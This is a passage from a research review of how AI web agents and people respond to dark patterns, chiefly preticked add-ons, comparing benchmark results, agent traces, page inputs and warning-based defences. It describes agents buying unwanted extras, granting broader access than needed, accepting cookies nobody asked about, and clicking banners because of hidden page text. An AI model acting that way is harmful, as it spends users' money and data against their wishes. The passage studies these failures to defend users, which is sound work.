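| Disguised ad | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Confirm-shaming | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Pop-up ad | 13.8% | 0% |
| Fake social proof | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Forced action | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| False hierarchy | 0% | 0% |
| **DECEPTICON, generated sites** | | |
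| Sneaking | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 95.9% |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 65.0% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 50.9% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 76.8% |
| Social proof | 17.7% | 88.6% |

A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* designs, and with *d* as the difference between a design's two ranks, the formula is

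ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

GPT-5 and people tend to fail on the same designs in SusBench but not in DECEPTICON. The rank correlation (ρ) between their failures across designs is about 0.83 in SusBench (Σ*d*² = 20.5) and −0.2 in DECEPTICON (Σ*d*² = 42). The pattern holds for all the agents, with ρ between 0.78 and 0.93 in SusBench and between −0.2 and 0.26 in DECEPTICON.

The correlation between people and GPT-5 in SusBench comes entirely from the four hardest designs, which are in the same order of difficulty for both. Their results on the five easiest designs are unrelated, though the differences among those designs are small. Preselection was the second most misleading design for people and for each of the five agents, which is more useful for a developer to know than the correlation.

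The hidden-information score is somewhat questionable because a shopper fails whenever she doesn't open the hidden text, even if she buys what she wanted. The correlation is still 0.76 without that category.

With only six categories, DECEPTICON's correlation of −0.2 is a poor estimate of how human and agent rankings relate. A different set of dark patterns could easily have produced a moderately positive number. But the gaps between people and agents on individual categories are far too large to be chance. In DECEPTICON, social proof misled people less than any other category did, but it misled GPT-5 more than any category except obstruction.

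### Why the rankings clash

The two benchmarks gave very similar results for the designs most like a preticked box. Preselection in SusBench misled people 56% of the time and GPT-5 63%, while sneaking in DECEPTICON misled people 55% of the time and GPT-5 63%. The results differed for other designs, most of all social proof. People resisted it in both benchmarks, but GPT-5 fell for it 7% of the time in SusBench and 89% in DECEPTICON.

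Vague goals could explain much of that difference. SusBench's template for fake social proof shows an offer for a protection plan, a claim such as "99% of all customers" choose it, and a button for refusing. The user asked for a product, not a plan, so the plan's popularity gives the agent little reason to buy it. One task in DECEPTICON is to "purchase the best Air Fryer". An agent with no clear way to judge which one is best will look for clues, such as a message about popularity. The agents in the grocery experiment also followed satisfaction labels more often than preselections.

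If vague goals caused the clash, the gap between GPT-5 and people should be largest for dark patterns that offer reasons to prefer one product. The gap is 71 points for social proof, 54 for urgency (countdowns and low-stock warnings) and 8 for sneaking. Removing social proof and urgency from DECEPTICON raises the rank correlation from −0.2 to 0.4.

Vague instructions don't fully explain this difference. People had the same instructions, yet social proof rarely worked on them, perhaps because years of online shopping have taught them to distrust it. Vagueness also doesn't explain the 52-point gap for obstruction, where the goal can be as clear as cancelling a subscription.

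Differences between the benchmarks' categories explain less of the disagreement. SusBench has no urgency or obstruction category, and leaving both out of DECEPTICON makes the correlation −0.4, slightly worse than before. Four categories are too few for a reliable correlation, but the result gives no reason to think that matching the categories would make the benchmarks agree.

The wide gap between people and agents in DECEPTICON is not limited to websites written by an AI model, since it also appears on archived pages from real sites. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the dark patterns on generated sites and 69.9% on archived pages, while people fell for 31.0% and 33.4%.

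The human ranking did change, however. Sneaking misled people 54.5% of the time on generated sites but only 31.2% of the time on archived pages, and fell from first place to fourth. The two human rankings have a correlation of only 0.6. A ranking from one human study may therefore not predict how other websites affect people, let alone agents. Part of this instability is due to small numbers, since the archived pages include just four examples of urgency, five of obstruction and six of social proof.

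Sneaking is much better represented, with 45 of the 100 archived pages. If GPT-5 fell for the other categories as often on archived pages as on generated ones, its overall rate of 69.9% implies that it fell for about 74% of the sneaking pages, compared with 31% for people. That assumption is untested, but the estimate suggests that GPT-5 may have done worse relative to people on real sites than the close match on generated sites implies.

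### Larger models and longer reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that larger models and more reasoning made dark patterns more effective. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with three limits on how many tokens (fragments of words) it could use for reasoning. The last column below gives the calculated minimum share of attempts in which the agent neither reached its goal nor fell for the dark pattern.

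| Model and setting | Reached the goal | Fell for the dark pattern | Did neither, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 11.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
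| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% |

The smallest Qwen model did neither in at least 44% of its attempts. A model that gets stuck before the checkout can't buy the unwanted extra, which lowers its rate of falling for the dark pattern. If we leave out attempts that ended in neither result, the four Qwen models fell for the dark pattern at least 79%, 84%, 76% and 74% of the time, from smallest to largest. Because these are minimums, the true rates could still increase with model size, but these figures give no sign that they do.

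The same problem affects Gemini's shortest reasoning limit, but not the increase from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, where the model fell for more dark patterns and also reached its goal less often. In one task, a pop-up urged shoppers to buy "Air Fryer B" before it disappeared. The model dismissed the message as marketing and chose another fryer when limited to 256 tokens. With 16,384 tokens, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

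Even this increase may be due to chance. The percentages for the two longer limits match fractions of 52, such as 30/52 and 37/52, which suggests a small sample. The figure for OpenAI's o3 rose only slightly, from 67.2% at low reasoning effort to 70.2% at high effort.

TrickyArena seems to support the idea that better agents are easier to mislead, and weaker agents getting stuck explains only part of the difference. Browser Use and Skyvern fell for the dark pattern in 77% and 72% of the tasks they completed. The three weakest agents fell for it in only 22% to 31% of the tasks they completed, though those may have been the easier tasks. All six agents ran on GPT-4o, so the comparison is between scaffolds and doesn't show what a larger model would do.

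These findings are compatible with the grocery experiment, even though they appear to contradict it. Halimeh and colleagues found that flagship models kept fewer preselected products than small models, and that high reasoning weakened the default effect. But DECEPTICON's scaling results combine six categories, and sneaking accounts for only 90 of the 600 tasks. If more reasoning made agents 20 percentage points less likely to fall for sneaking and 10 points more likely to fall for the other categories, the combined rate would rise by 5.5 points, hiding the agents' improvement at rejecting unwanted extras.

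DECEPTICON's results for individual models hint at this kind of split. In the same simple scaffold, sneaking misled GPT-4o 81.3% of the time and the newer, more capable GPT-5 62.5%. Social proof misled them almost equally often (90.0% and 88.6%), and urgency misled GPT-5 slightly more often than GPT-4o. The grocery experiment found a similar split between preselections and satisfaction labels when it increased reasoning. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's total score on dark patterns whether it has become better or worse at handling defaults.

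### The same offer without the tick

Neither SusBench nor DECEPTICON can measure a default effect, because neither compares a ticked box with the same box left empty. SusBench records only what happens when the dark pattern is present. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for personal assistants, describes DECEPTICON and TrickyArena as using "clean controls", but a page without the dark pattern is different from a page with the same box left unticked.

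Cuvin and colleagues made their control pages by removing the dark pattern. On those pages, every agent reached its goal at least 98.7% of the time and none fell for the dark pattern. This shows that the tasks were possible and that the agents rarely failed for other reasons. But if the dark pattern was a preselected vase and the control page has no vase, the agent has nothing to reject. We therefore can't tell from the control result whether an agent keeps whatever is already selected or would have added the vase itself.

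SusBench contains a rough substitute. One of its false-hierarchy templates shows two buttons, a $10 protection plan and "No protection", and the shopper must press one before adding the product to the cart. The plan's button is more prominent, but neither option is preselected. People never fell for false hierarchy, and the five agents together fell for it about once. When the page preselected the extra, people kept it 56% of the time and agents 75% of the time.

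That contrast suggests a large default effect for both groups, but the pages differ in other ways. The preselection template puts its plans below the "Add to cart" button, where a shopper can miss them, while the false hierarchy template puts its buttons above it. Prices, products and websites also vary, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from preselection alone.

In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a properly matched comparison for a different kind of default. Their agents had to choose how much access to grant to finish a task. One option gave exactly the access needed, a broad option gave more, and a third denied access. The researchers changed only the presentation and kept the task, layout, labels and consequences the same. The table shows how often agents granted exactly the access needed on tasks that involved one permission.

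| Model | Neutral page | Broad option preselected | Correct option preselected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 38% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72% | 12% | 100% |
| GPT6-Luna | 88% | 46% | 100% |

GPT6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model than any in the three benchmarks, finished all of these tasks, so its mistakes on the neutral and broad pages must all have been grants of too much access. Its error rate was 12% on the neutral pages and 54% on the pages that preselected the broad option, so the broad default added 42 points. Preselecting the correct option eliminated the mistakes the model made on the neutral pages.

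Highlighting the broad option without selecting it had a smaller effect on GPT6-Luna than preselecting it, reducing correct choices to 64%. In SusBench, too, a prominent button misled shoppers far less often than a preselection did. The effect of preselection also depended on the task. On tasks with two permissions, GPT6-Luna chose correctly every time on the neutral page and 90% of the time when the broad options were preselected. With only 20 such cases per condition, the difference is about two cases.

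Excess access is less clearly unwanted than a $14 insurance policy, because it costs nothing at the time and the task still succeeds. Wang and colleagues judged the choices by the security principle that a program should have no more access than it needs, but a user might not think to mention that principle. They also tested no people, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the same permission screens would mislead a human as often. SusBench and DECEPTICON tested people but didn't include a version of the offer with the box unticked.

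## What agents' traces and inputs show about how preselected options get through

When an agent buys unwanted insurance, its trace can sometimes reveal whether it overlooked the tick or read it and moved on.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected traces for 16 dark patterns. They built a separate website for each, in the style of popular shops, social networks and video services, and gave each site one task. In the task closest to the airline's page, the user wants to subscribe to a content creator's store. The sign-up page has a preticked box that lets the site share the user's personal information for personalised advertising, and the agent avoids the dark pattern only if it unticks the box.

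Of the six agents tested, the four general models running in Browser Use (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) all left the box ticked. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products built for operating computers, and both stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

It is unclear whether the ticked box made the agents pause. Both paused on the same four sites, where the task was to subscribe to a creator and data sharing was preselected. Tang and colleagues attribute the pauses to safety policies that require confirmation before sensitive steps such as subscriptions. An agent with such a policy might pause even if the box were empty. When the box is ticked, a user who replies "yes, subscribe" without seeing the page would still share her data.

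Tang and colleagues also recruited 22 people, who did half of the tasks alone and watched an agent do the rest. Of those who encountered the preticked box while working alone, 33.3% unticked it. That percentage is consistent with 4 out of 12 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 61%, a range that includes the 44.1% in SusBench. The participants entered invented personal details, so they had little reason to protect that information. Four agents and about a dozen people are too few to show which group this box misleads more often.

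### "Already checked"

The traces are more informative than the scores. Tang and colleagues required each Browser Use agent to write its reasons alongside every action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned the ticked box and left it ticked. One wrote that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one."

This rules out the simplest explanation for that run, that the model missed or misread the tick. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user, and skip corrections that take extra steps. The quoted sentence fits another explanation at least as well. Many forms won't submit until the user has ticked a box, for example to accept the terms. An agent looking for boxes it still has to tick would count this one as done and never consider unticking it, so it wouldn't be leaving the box ticked to save a step.

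The subscription site had no version with an empty box, which would have separated these explanations. An agent that saves steps should leave the box empty, while an agent that thinks the form needs a tick should add one. The second agent would share the data whether or not the box was preticked, so the default effect would be zero even though the agent was wrong every time.

Tang and colleagues' explanation fits another of their sites better. There, the user asks for one pack of paper towels and the shop slips an extra item into the cart. All four general models paid for it, while the two purpose-built agents and 70% of people working alone removed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the duplicate in its trace and then checked out. The user had specified one pack, so the agent had no grounds for treating the quantity as outside its task.

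Tang and colleagues do not report any comment about the tick from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either model may have missed it, or read it without mentioning it.

When an agent avoids a dark pattern without mentioning it, it is just as unclear whether the agent noticed the pattern. All six agents got past the countdown timer, the low-stock warning and the guilt-inducing button, yet no agent explicitly recognised a dark pattern on more than six of the 16 sites. GPT-4o avoided a product with an emotional sales pitch and explained that it was "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which weak agents had escaped a dark pattern while failing the task, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or given up.

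An agent that takes the shortest route through a site will therefore avoid many dark patterns by luck, but not preselected options, because the shortest route leaves them selected. This may partly explain why preselection ranked so high for every agent in SusBench.

### People who skim

People describe making the same mistake in a different way from agents. Five of Tang and colleagues' participants said they scanned pages for anything that stood out, and some accepted compulsory registration because they had come to expect it from other sites. In Guo and colleagues' SusBench interviews, one person said they gave such offers a glance at most, and another described clicking by reflex.

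Most of these remarks concern hidden terms, registration forms and pop-ups. Guo and colleagues infer that reflexes also explain failures on preselection, since a person has to notice the selected option before changing it. The participant who directly discussed preselection said they had become more careful with it over time. So it is plausible that people overlook preselected boxes, but the evidence is indirect and comes from people explaining their behavior afterwards.

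If the inference is right, people failed on this kind of design because they didn't read the box, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 read it and carried on. A human experiment could then correctly predict that agents will fail on a page but still be a poor guide to fixing the problem.

### Ignoring, trusting and reasoning badly

Cuvin and colleagues read the reasoning of agents that failed in DECEPTICON and found three common patterns:

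- **Ignoring.** A shop adds a donation to the cart, and the agent neither removes it nor mentions it.
- **Trusting.** Two air fryers both cost $882.90, but the page claims that one has come down from $1,669.99. The agent buys that one as the better value.
- **Faulty reasoning.** A site asks whether the user opposes "not allowing" it to share her data. The agent recognises the double negative as deceptive, works out that the phrase means "allow", decides that it doesn't want to allow sharing, and answers yes, which allows it.

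The donation is the closest of the three to the airline's insurance. But an agent can also notice a preselected extra and still leave it selected. Cuvin and colleagues warned one agent, which was buying a 3D printer, about manipulative designs, including preticked add-ons. The agent observed that express shipping was already selected and cost almost ten dollars, which it called "a bit pricey". It said it would note this, guessed that it would want the printer quickly, and scrolled down to look for the checkout button.

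The agent mistakenly put off the decision while moving towards the point where it could no longer make it. It also wrongly gave a reason for keeping the default, writing as though the printer were for itself. The trace looks like an example of thinking first of reasons for the default, as people may do, but a model could write such a sentence simply because shoppers often do.

Another agent, sent to buy a gaming headset stand, found an item called "Packaging" in its cart. It noted that the $928.20 total was higher than it had expected, attributed this to quality materials, and proceeded to checkout.

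Both agents had read the price of the unwanted extra, or at least its effect on the total, so a clearer view of the page would not have helped them, though it would help an agent that never saw the donation. Cuvin and colleagues give examples of the three patterns but don't count how often each occurs with preselected options, so a developer can't tell from the traces which problem to expect more often.

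### How far to trust a stated reason

All of this assumes that the reasons agents give at least partly explain their actions. Tang and colleagues warn that these reasons may be rationalisations, and cite work by Miles Turpin and colleagues on language models whose explanations don't reflect what produced their answers.

Operator's stated reasons are the least trustworthy. Operator doesn't normally display its reasons, so Tang and colleagues waited until it had finished and then asked it to "Provide your reasons for each decision at every step." The model could have written a sensible justification for each action even if nothing like it had played a part at the time. The Browser Use agents wrote their reasons before the scaffold carried out each action, so those reasons could at least have influenced the action.

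People's explanations have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues' participants watched recordings of themselves and explained their choices afterwards. Figures on cookie banners suggest that such accounts can differ widely from behavior. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 33% said they customize their cookie choices, and a 2023 study of actual visitors by the company Advance Metrics in which 0.4% opened the detailed settings. The gap is very large, although the two studies covered different people and different banners.

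A trace is better evidence of what an agent perceived than of why it acted. An agent that writes down the price of express shipping has read it. But if an agent writes "already checked" when it leaves a box ticked, an experimenter would have to change the page to learn whether that was the real reason. For example, the form could state that the subscription works with the box empty. If the agent had left the box ticked because it thought the form required a tick, it should now untick the box more often.

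### Page code and screenshots

An agent can act on a preselected tick only if the tick appears in its input. SusBench ran Claude Sonnet 4 both with and without page code, which allows a rough comparison of the two setups.

| Share of encounters avoided | Preselection | Pop-up ads | Disguised ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Screenshots and page code** | | | |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 93.1% | 46.7% |
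| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 36.7% | 100% | 69.0% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| **Screenshots only** | | | |
| Anthropic's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.8% | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| OpenAI's agent | 24.1% | 65.5% | 83.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did better on preselection and pop-ups with page code than without it, but worse on disguised ads. Guo and colleagues examined the traces for reasons. Some pop-ups had a faint close button in the corner that was hard to see in a screenshot but appeared in the page code as a separate element. On some disguised ads, Browser Use drew a box around the fake button and left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. The screenshot-only agents saw the button and the label together.

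For pop-ups and disguised ads, the results completely separate the agents that had page code from the two that didn't, which makes the input a convincing explanation. The preselection results don't separate this way. In the combined reconstructed counts from the previous section, the three agents with page code avoided about 28% of preselections and the two without it avoided about 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had page code but did worst of the five.

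Claude Sonnet 4's 15-point gap on preselection would arise by chance about one time in five, and the two scaffolds differ in more than their input. Page code may help an agent notice a preselected plan, but these results are also consistent with little or no benefit.

Cuvin and colleagues tested the same open model, GLM-4.5V, with different inputs. It fell for 45% of dark patterns with only the accessibility tree, and 65% with screenshots that had a number on each clickable element. It also got stuck more often with the tree. Without those failed attempts, the rates are about 61% and 74%. Judging by the percentages, there were apparently only 60 tasks, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. These figures combine all six categories of dark pattern.

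Ersoy and colleagues tested three agents with and without vision. With vision, all three completed fewer tasks. Browser Use and WebArena also fell for more dark patterns, while DoBrowser fell for fewer. Agents can also miss things when they rely on text. In one run without vision, Browser Use kept clicking items behind open pop-ups, apparently without detecting that the pop-ups were in the way, and eventually pressed a "donate now" button.

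### Changes that people can't see

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) show that text no visitor sees can strongly affect what agents click. They copied an Austrian newspaper's website and had three models navigate it in Browser Use, with tasks that included taking out a subscription. None of the models ever clicked a banner's "Order Now" button when the button was only part of the image. After the researchers added an off-screen description of the banner to the page code, the models clicked the banner in 29 of 30 runs.

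A tick could disappear in the same way. If a site draws its own tick and leaves the "checked" attribute out of the code, a person sees an ordinary preticked box, while an agent that depends on text has no sign that anything is selected. An experiment with people would find the same default effect whether or not the code included the attribute.

Ersoy and colleagues tried changes like this on a pop-up that pushes a free trial and hides the refusal behind "more options". The pop-up had no preselected option, but the test shows how sensitive agents are to the way a page is built. For Browser Use, changes that barely affected the appearance, such as replacing button text with pictures of the same text, lowered task completion by 83% and the rate of falling for the pop-up by 42%. Visible changes, such as moving the buttons and enlarging the accept button, lowered completion by 17% and did not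 change the rate of falling for the pop-up.

Browser Use often made no progress because it understood the altered pop-up less well, not because it had become more careful. Three of the six agents showed no change because they had neither completed this task nor been misled by the pop-up before the change. Each version of the page also had only three runs.

An agent may also not scroll far enough to reach the preselected option. Nitu and colleagues put a discount code ten pages down a long feed and asked the models to find it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scrolled an average of 0.7 times per run, GPT-4o 0.8 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.5 times, and no run had more than five scrolls. On the SusBench pages with a preselected plan below the "Add to cart" button, an agent or a person who presses the button as soon as it appears could buy the plan before it has been on screen.

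### A cookie banner that needed no answer

If agents keep defaults because doing nothing is easiest, they should also leave a banner alone when they can safely ignore it. Nitu and colleagues tested this in a study of privacy rather than defaults. They asked the three models to summarise the headline article and placed one of three cookie banners on the page. Each banner had an "Accept All" button, but the agent had to open a second panel to find "Deny All".

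| Runs in which the model accepted all cookies | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Footer that the agent could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dialog that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dialog with pushy, contradictory claims | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The default with the cookie footer is not to accept. The agent could read the article without clicking anything, and nobody had asked it to deal with cookies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still took an extra step to accept them in every run. Repeated runs of one model on one page tend to give similar results, so it is safer to count this as two models out of three than as 20 runs out of 30.

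Many people leave such banners alone. In the Advance Metrics study that Bećirović and colleagues cite, 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything and 5.3% rejected everything. Bećirović and colleagues advise caution because the study wasn't peer reviewed. The 68% figure also combines people who did nothing with people who closed the banner. Even so, of the three models, only GPT-4o's response to the footer resembles that of most visitors.

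### One tick, several explanations

In Tang and colleagues' study, which also ran them in Browser Use, all three models left the preticked data-sharing box ticked. GPT-4o's results fit inertia fairly well. It left the box ticked, ignored the footer when it could, and usually took the one-click way out when a dialog blocked the page. But an agent that leaves alone every setting the user didn't mention would also leave the box ticked and ignore the footer.

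Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash left the tick in place but took extra steps to answer the footer, even though the user had asked only for a summary. Inertia doesn't fit this behavior. Neither does the idea that agents treat unmentioned settings as outside their task, or Tang and colleagues' idea that agents skip whatever the task doesn't require.

These two models don't seem to accept whatever a site proposes. Neither accepted the pushy dialog, and when Nitu and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a newspaper subscription, it took the cheapest tier in 24 of 30 runs.

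A better explanation is that agents treat the page as a list of steps to complete. They would then answer an open banner in the quickest way available, but leave a ticked box alone because that step looks finished. The remark "already checked" fits this explanation, and so do the results in SusBench, where agents almost never took a protection plan when they had to choose but usually kept one that was preselected. The agents could evidently tell that the user didn't want a plan, but they seem to have used that knowledge only when no option was preselected.

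The pushy dialog also doesn't fit this explanation well. None of the models accepted it or opened the panel with the "Deny All" button, so they appear to have left it unanswered. The dialog's wording may have made them suspicious. If so, suspicion can override the habit of completing steps, though a preticked box gives an agent little reason to be suspicious.

A footer whose only visible button is "Deny All" would test the explanation directly. A model that completes open steps should press the button, while one that goes along with what the site's owner wants, or that tends to do nothing, should not.

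The evidence for this explanation comes from a few pages and from models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can still make the mistake, since GPT6-Luna often granted too much access when Wang and colleagues' permission screens preselected it. Its choices alone don't show whether it overlooked the narrower option, trusted the page or treated the choice as already made.

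## What happens when agents or people are warned about defaults

Warnings can protect users, and they can also test explanations of why an agent accepts a default. If an agent buys the airline's insurance because it never noticed the ticked box, telling it about the box should stop the purchase. If it still buys the insurance, something else is causing it to leave the box ticked.

A warning can do more than draw attention, which complicates the test. "Watch out for preticked extras" also implies that the user doesn't want them and that the agent may remove them. An agent that had seen the box but considered it outside its task might now untick it. So if a warning works, inattention is only one of several possible explanations for the original error. But it is good evidence against simple inattention if the agent still accepts the extras after a clear warning.

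### People who know about the default

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a record of which treatment a patient would want if too ill to say. The form had a default answer. Some people learned about the default before they chose, and others learned afterwards and could then revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

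*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Be Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could give real money to climate protection. A default amount raised what they gave, and telling them that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference. Yavor Paunov, Michaela Wänke and Tobias Vogel (2019) found that explaining how a default works can make it more effective, perhaps because openness makes the person who set it seem more trustworthy.

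In experiments by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016), disclosing a default did little to weaken it, but prompting people to spell out their own preferences weakened it. This fits the idea that a default influences which reasons come to mind, since knowing about the default doesn't bring the missing reasons to mind.

These results suggest that inattention isn't the main cause of default effects, at least on simple forms. But many of the participants probably had no strong preference, so they could reasonably keep the default after learning about it. A traveller who has firmly decided against insurance might remove it if someone pointed out the ticked box.

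### Describing the trick to an agent

Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences on four models, using all 600 of their generated tasks. The first added a description of six kinds of dark pattern to the agent's instructions, with examples such as preticked boxes for add-ons, and told the agent to avoid them. The second was a shorter warning that named the kind present on that site and explained how to avoid it.

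| Share of attempts in which the dark pattern worked | No warning | General description | Warning about the right category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 74.7% | 62.7% | 46.1% |

Cuvin and colleagues report average reductions in failures of 12% and 28.6%, but the table shows that these are percentage points. Relative to the original failure rate, the reductions are about 16% and 38%. The share of attempts that reached the user's goal rose from 23.4% with no warning to 42.6% with the first defence and 58.3% with the second, so the agents did not improve by giving up.

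In practice, the second defence would need another model to inspect each page and choose a warning. Cuvin and colleagues always supplied the right warning, so the 28.6-point reduction depends on perfect detection. In a separate test of real detectors, the four models correctly identified the dark pattern at least once in 63% to 73% of tasks. If a warning helps only in those tasks, the reduction would be about 19 points. Even that estimate doesn't account for false alarms on pages without dark patterns.

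The improvement also varied widely between designs. Sneaking, the category that includes preticked add-ons, improved less than urgency and social proof. With the second defence, the rate for social proof fell to less than half its original level and the rate for urgency to less than a fifth. Given the number of tasks in each category, those two must account for at least 16.7 points of the 28.6-point average drop. The other four categories, including sneaking, therefore fell by at most about 18 points on average, from 70% to 52%, though sneaking alone could have fallen by more or less than that.

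Cuvin and colleagues suggest that agents struggle when avoiding a dark pattern takes several steps. The wording of the warnings may also have contributed. For urgency and social proof, the agent could follow the simple rule of picking any other item. For sneaking, it had to find the unwanted extra and remove it from the cart, or wait to pay until all the costs were clear.

Faulty reasoning was the most common problem in the traces of agents that failed despite a warning. One agent had just read a long description of manipulative designs when it reached a page of terms with a button marked "TLDR: ACCEPT". The scaffold had numbered the button 0 so that the model could refer to it. The agent guessed that the 0 meant "default option", took this as a reason to accept, and clicked the button as "the most efficient path forward".

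### Telling the agent exactly what to do

Ersoy and colleagues varied how specific the warning was. A general warning told the agent to be wary of deceptive designs. An intermediate one gave examples, such as pop-ups and services that a shop sneaks into the cart. A specific one told the agent what to do, such as removing the warranty from the cart before checkout.

The specific warnings worked best, but agents still fell for the dark patterns 43.0% of the time. Ersoy and colleagues call this a 31.8% reduction without saying whether they mean percentage points. If they do, the rate without a warning was about 75%. If they mean a relative reduction, it was about 63%, and the warnings lowered it by only 20 points.

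If an agent buys a warranty after being told to remove it, ignorance of the user's wishes can't explain the purchase. However, the 43.0% doesn't measure how often this happened, because it averages six agents over two scenarios, one with the warranty and a subscription pop-up, the other with an advertisement asking for donations. None of the specific instructions that Ersoy and colleagues list mentions the advertisement. The agents also completed only 39.4% of their tasks with these warnings, so some probably avoided the warranty by never reaching the checkout.

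### Warnings with and without the preselection

A warning can improve an agent's choices in general without making it better at resisting defaults. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to test the warning with and without a preselected option. Wang and colleagues did this with their permission screens, in which a broad option grants more access than the task needs.

| Correct choices, tasks with one permission | Neutral page | Broad option preselected | Difference |
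| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-32B** | | | |
| No safeguard | 82% | 38% | 44 points |
| Told to grant only the access needed | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| Told to check its own choice | 78% | 52% | 26 points |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | | | |
| No safeguard | 72% | 12% | 60 points |
| Told to grant only the access needed | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Told to check its own choice | 82% | 38% | 44 points |

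Telling Qwen3.5-9B to grant only the access needed raised its score both on the page with nothing preselected and on the page that preselected too much access, but the gap between the two scores grew from 60 to 70 points. The model followed the instruction nine times in ten on the first page, so it was evidently able to apply it, but it still failed four times in five on the second.

Without a safeguard, Qwen2.5-VL-32B finished 54% of the tasks with the wrong level of access when the broad option was preselected. With the self-check it never did so, but it finished only 52% of tasks. In the rest, it neither finished the task nor settled on the right option. It may have rejected the default but failed to select the alternative within its limit of 12 actions.

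The check also hurt performance when the default was correct. On pages that preselected exactly the access needed, Qwen2.5-VL-32B finished 64% of tasks without the check and 14% with it. A developer who tests warnings only on bad defaults would miss this drop.

Another safeguard resembles the human experiments in which people first spelled out their preferences. A second call to the model turned the user's request into a fixed rule and checked the agent's choice against it, so the safeguard protects the user only if the model writes the right rule. It almost eliminated the default's effect on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which chose correctly 72% of the time on the neutral page and 70% with the broad option preselected. But it also lowered scores on the neutral page, by 10 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 72% to 38% for Qwen3.5-9B.

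The most successful safeguard checked the agent's choice with a separate call to the same model, which did not see the screenshot. The agent listed the options' labels and descriptions, and the checking call chose from that list. If the two choices differed, both calls reconsidered, and the checking call made the final decision. Wang and colleagues tested this safeguard on pages that both preselected and highlighted the broad option. With it, all three of their models chose correctly at least 96% of the time and finished at least 98% of tasks. Without it, GPT6-Luna, the newest of the three, chose correctly only 40% of the time on those pages.

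These models could identify the right option from a plain list, even though they often picked the wrong one on the screen. In effect, the list turned a default into an active choice. The safeguard also added a second opinion and a direct question about how much access the task required, so removing the tick may not explain all of the improvement. To find out, an experimenter could repeat the test with the word "selected" beside the broad option in the list.

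### Looking for dark patterns as the whole task

Agents can be fairly good at recognising manipulative designs when that is their only task. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand sent an agent running on GPT-5 to the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californians have a legal right to see the data these companies hold about them. The agent went through each site's process for requesting this data and reported which of eight dark patterns it found. Sun and colleagues compared its reports with human judgments of 100 of the sites, leaving out the 13% of runs the agent could not complete.

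| What the agent received | Share of real dark patterns it found | Share of its reports that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| Definitions and the role of an expert auditor | 73.3% | 49.9% |
| The same, with examples | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| The same, with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 88.0% |

When asked to act as an auditor, the agent found more dark patterns, but about half of its reports were false alarms. Giving it examples eliminated most of the false alarms. A shopping agent told only to be suspicious might similarly remove things its user wanted.

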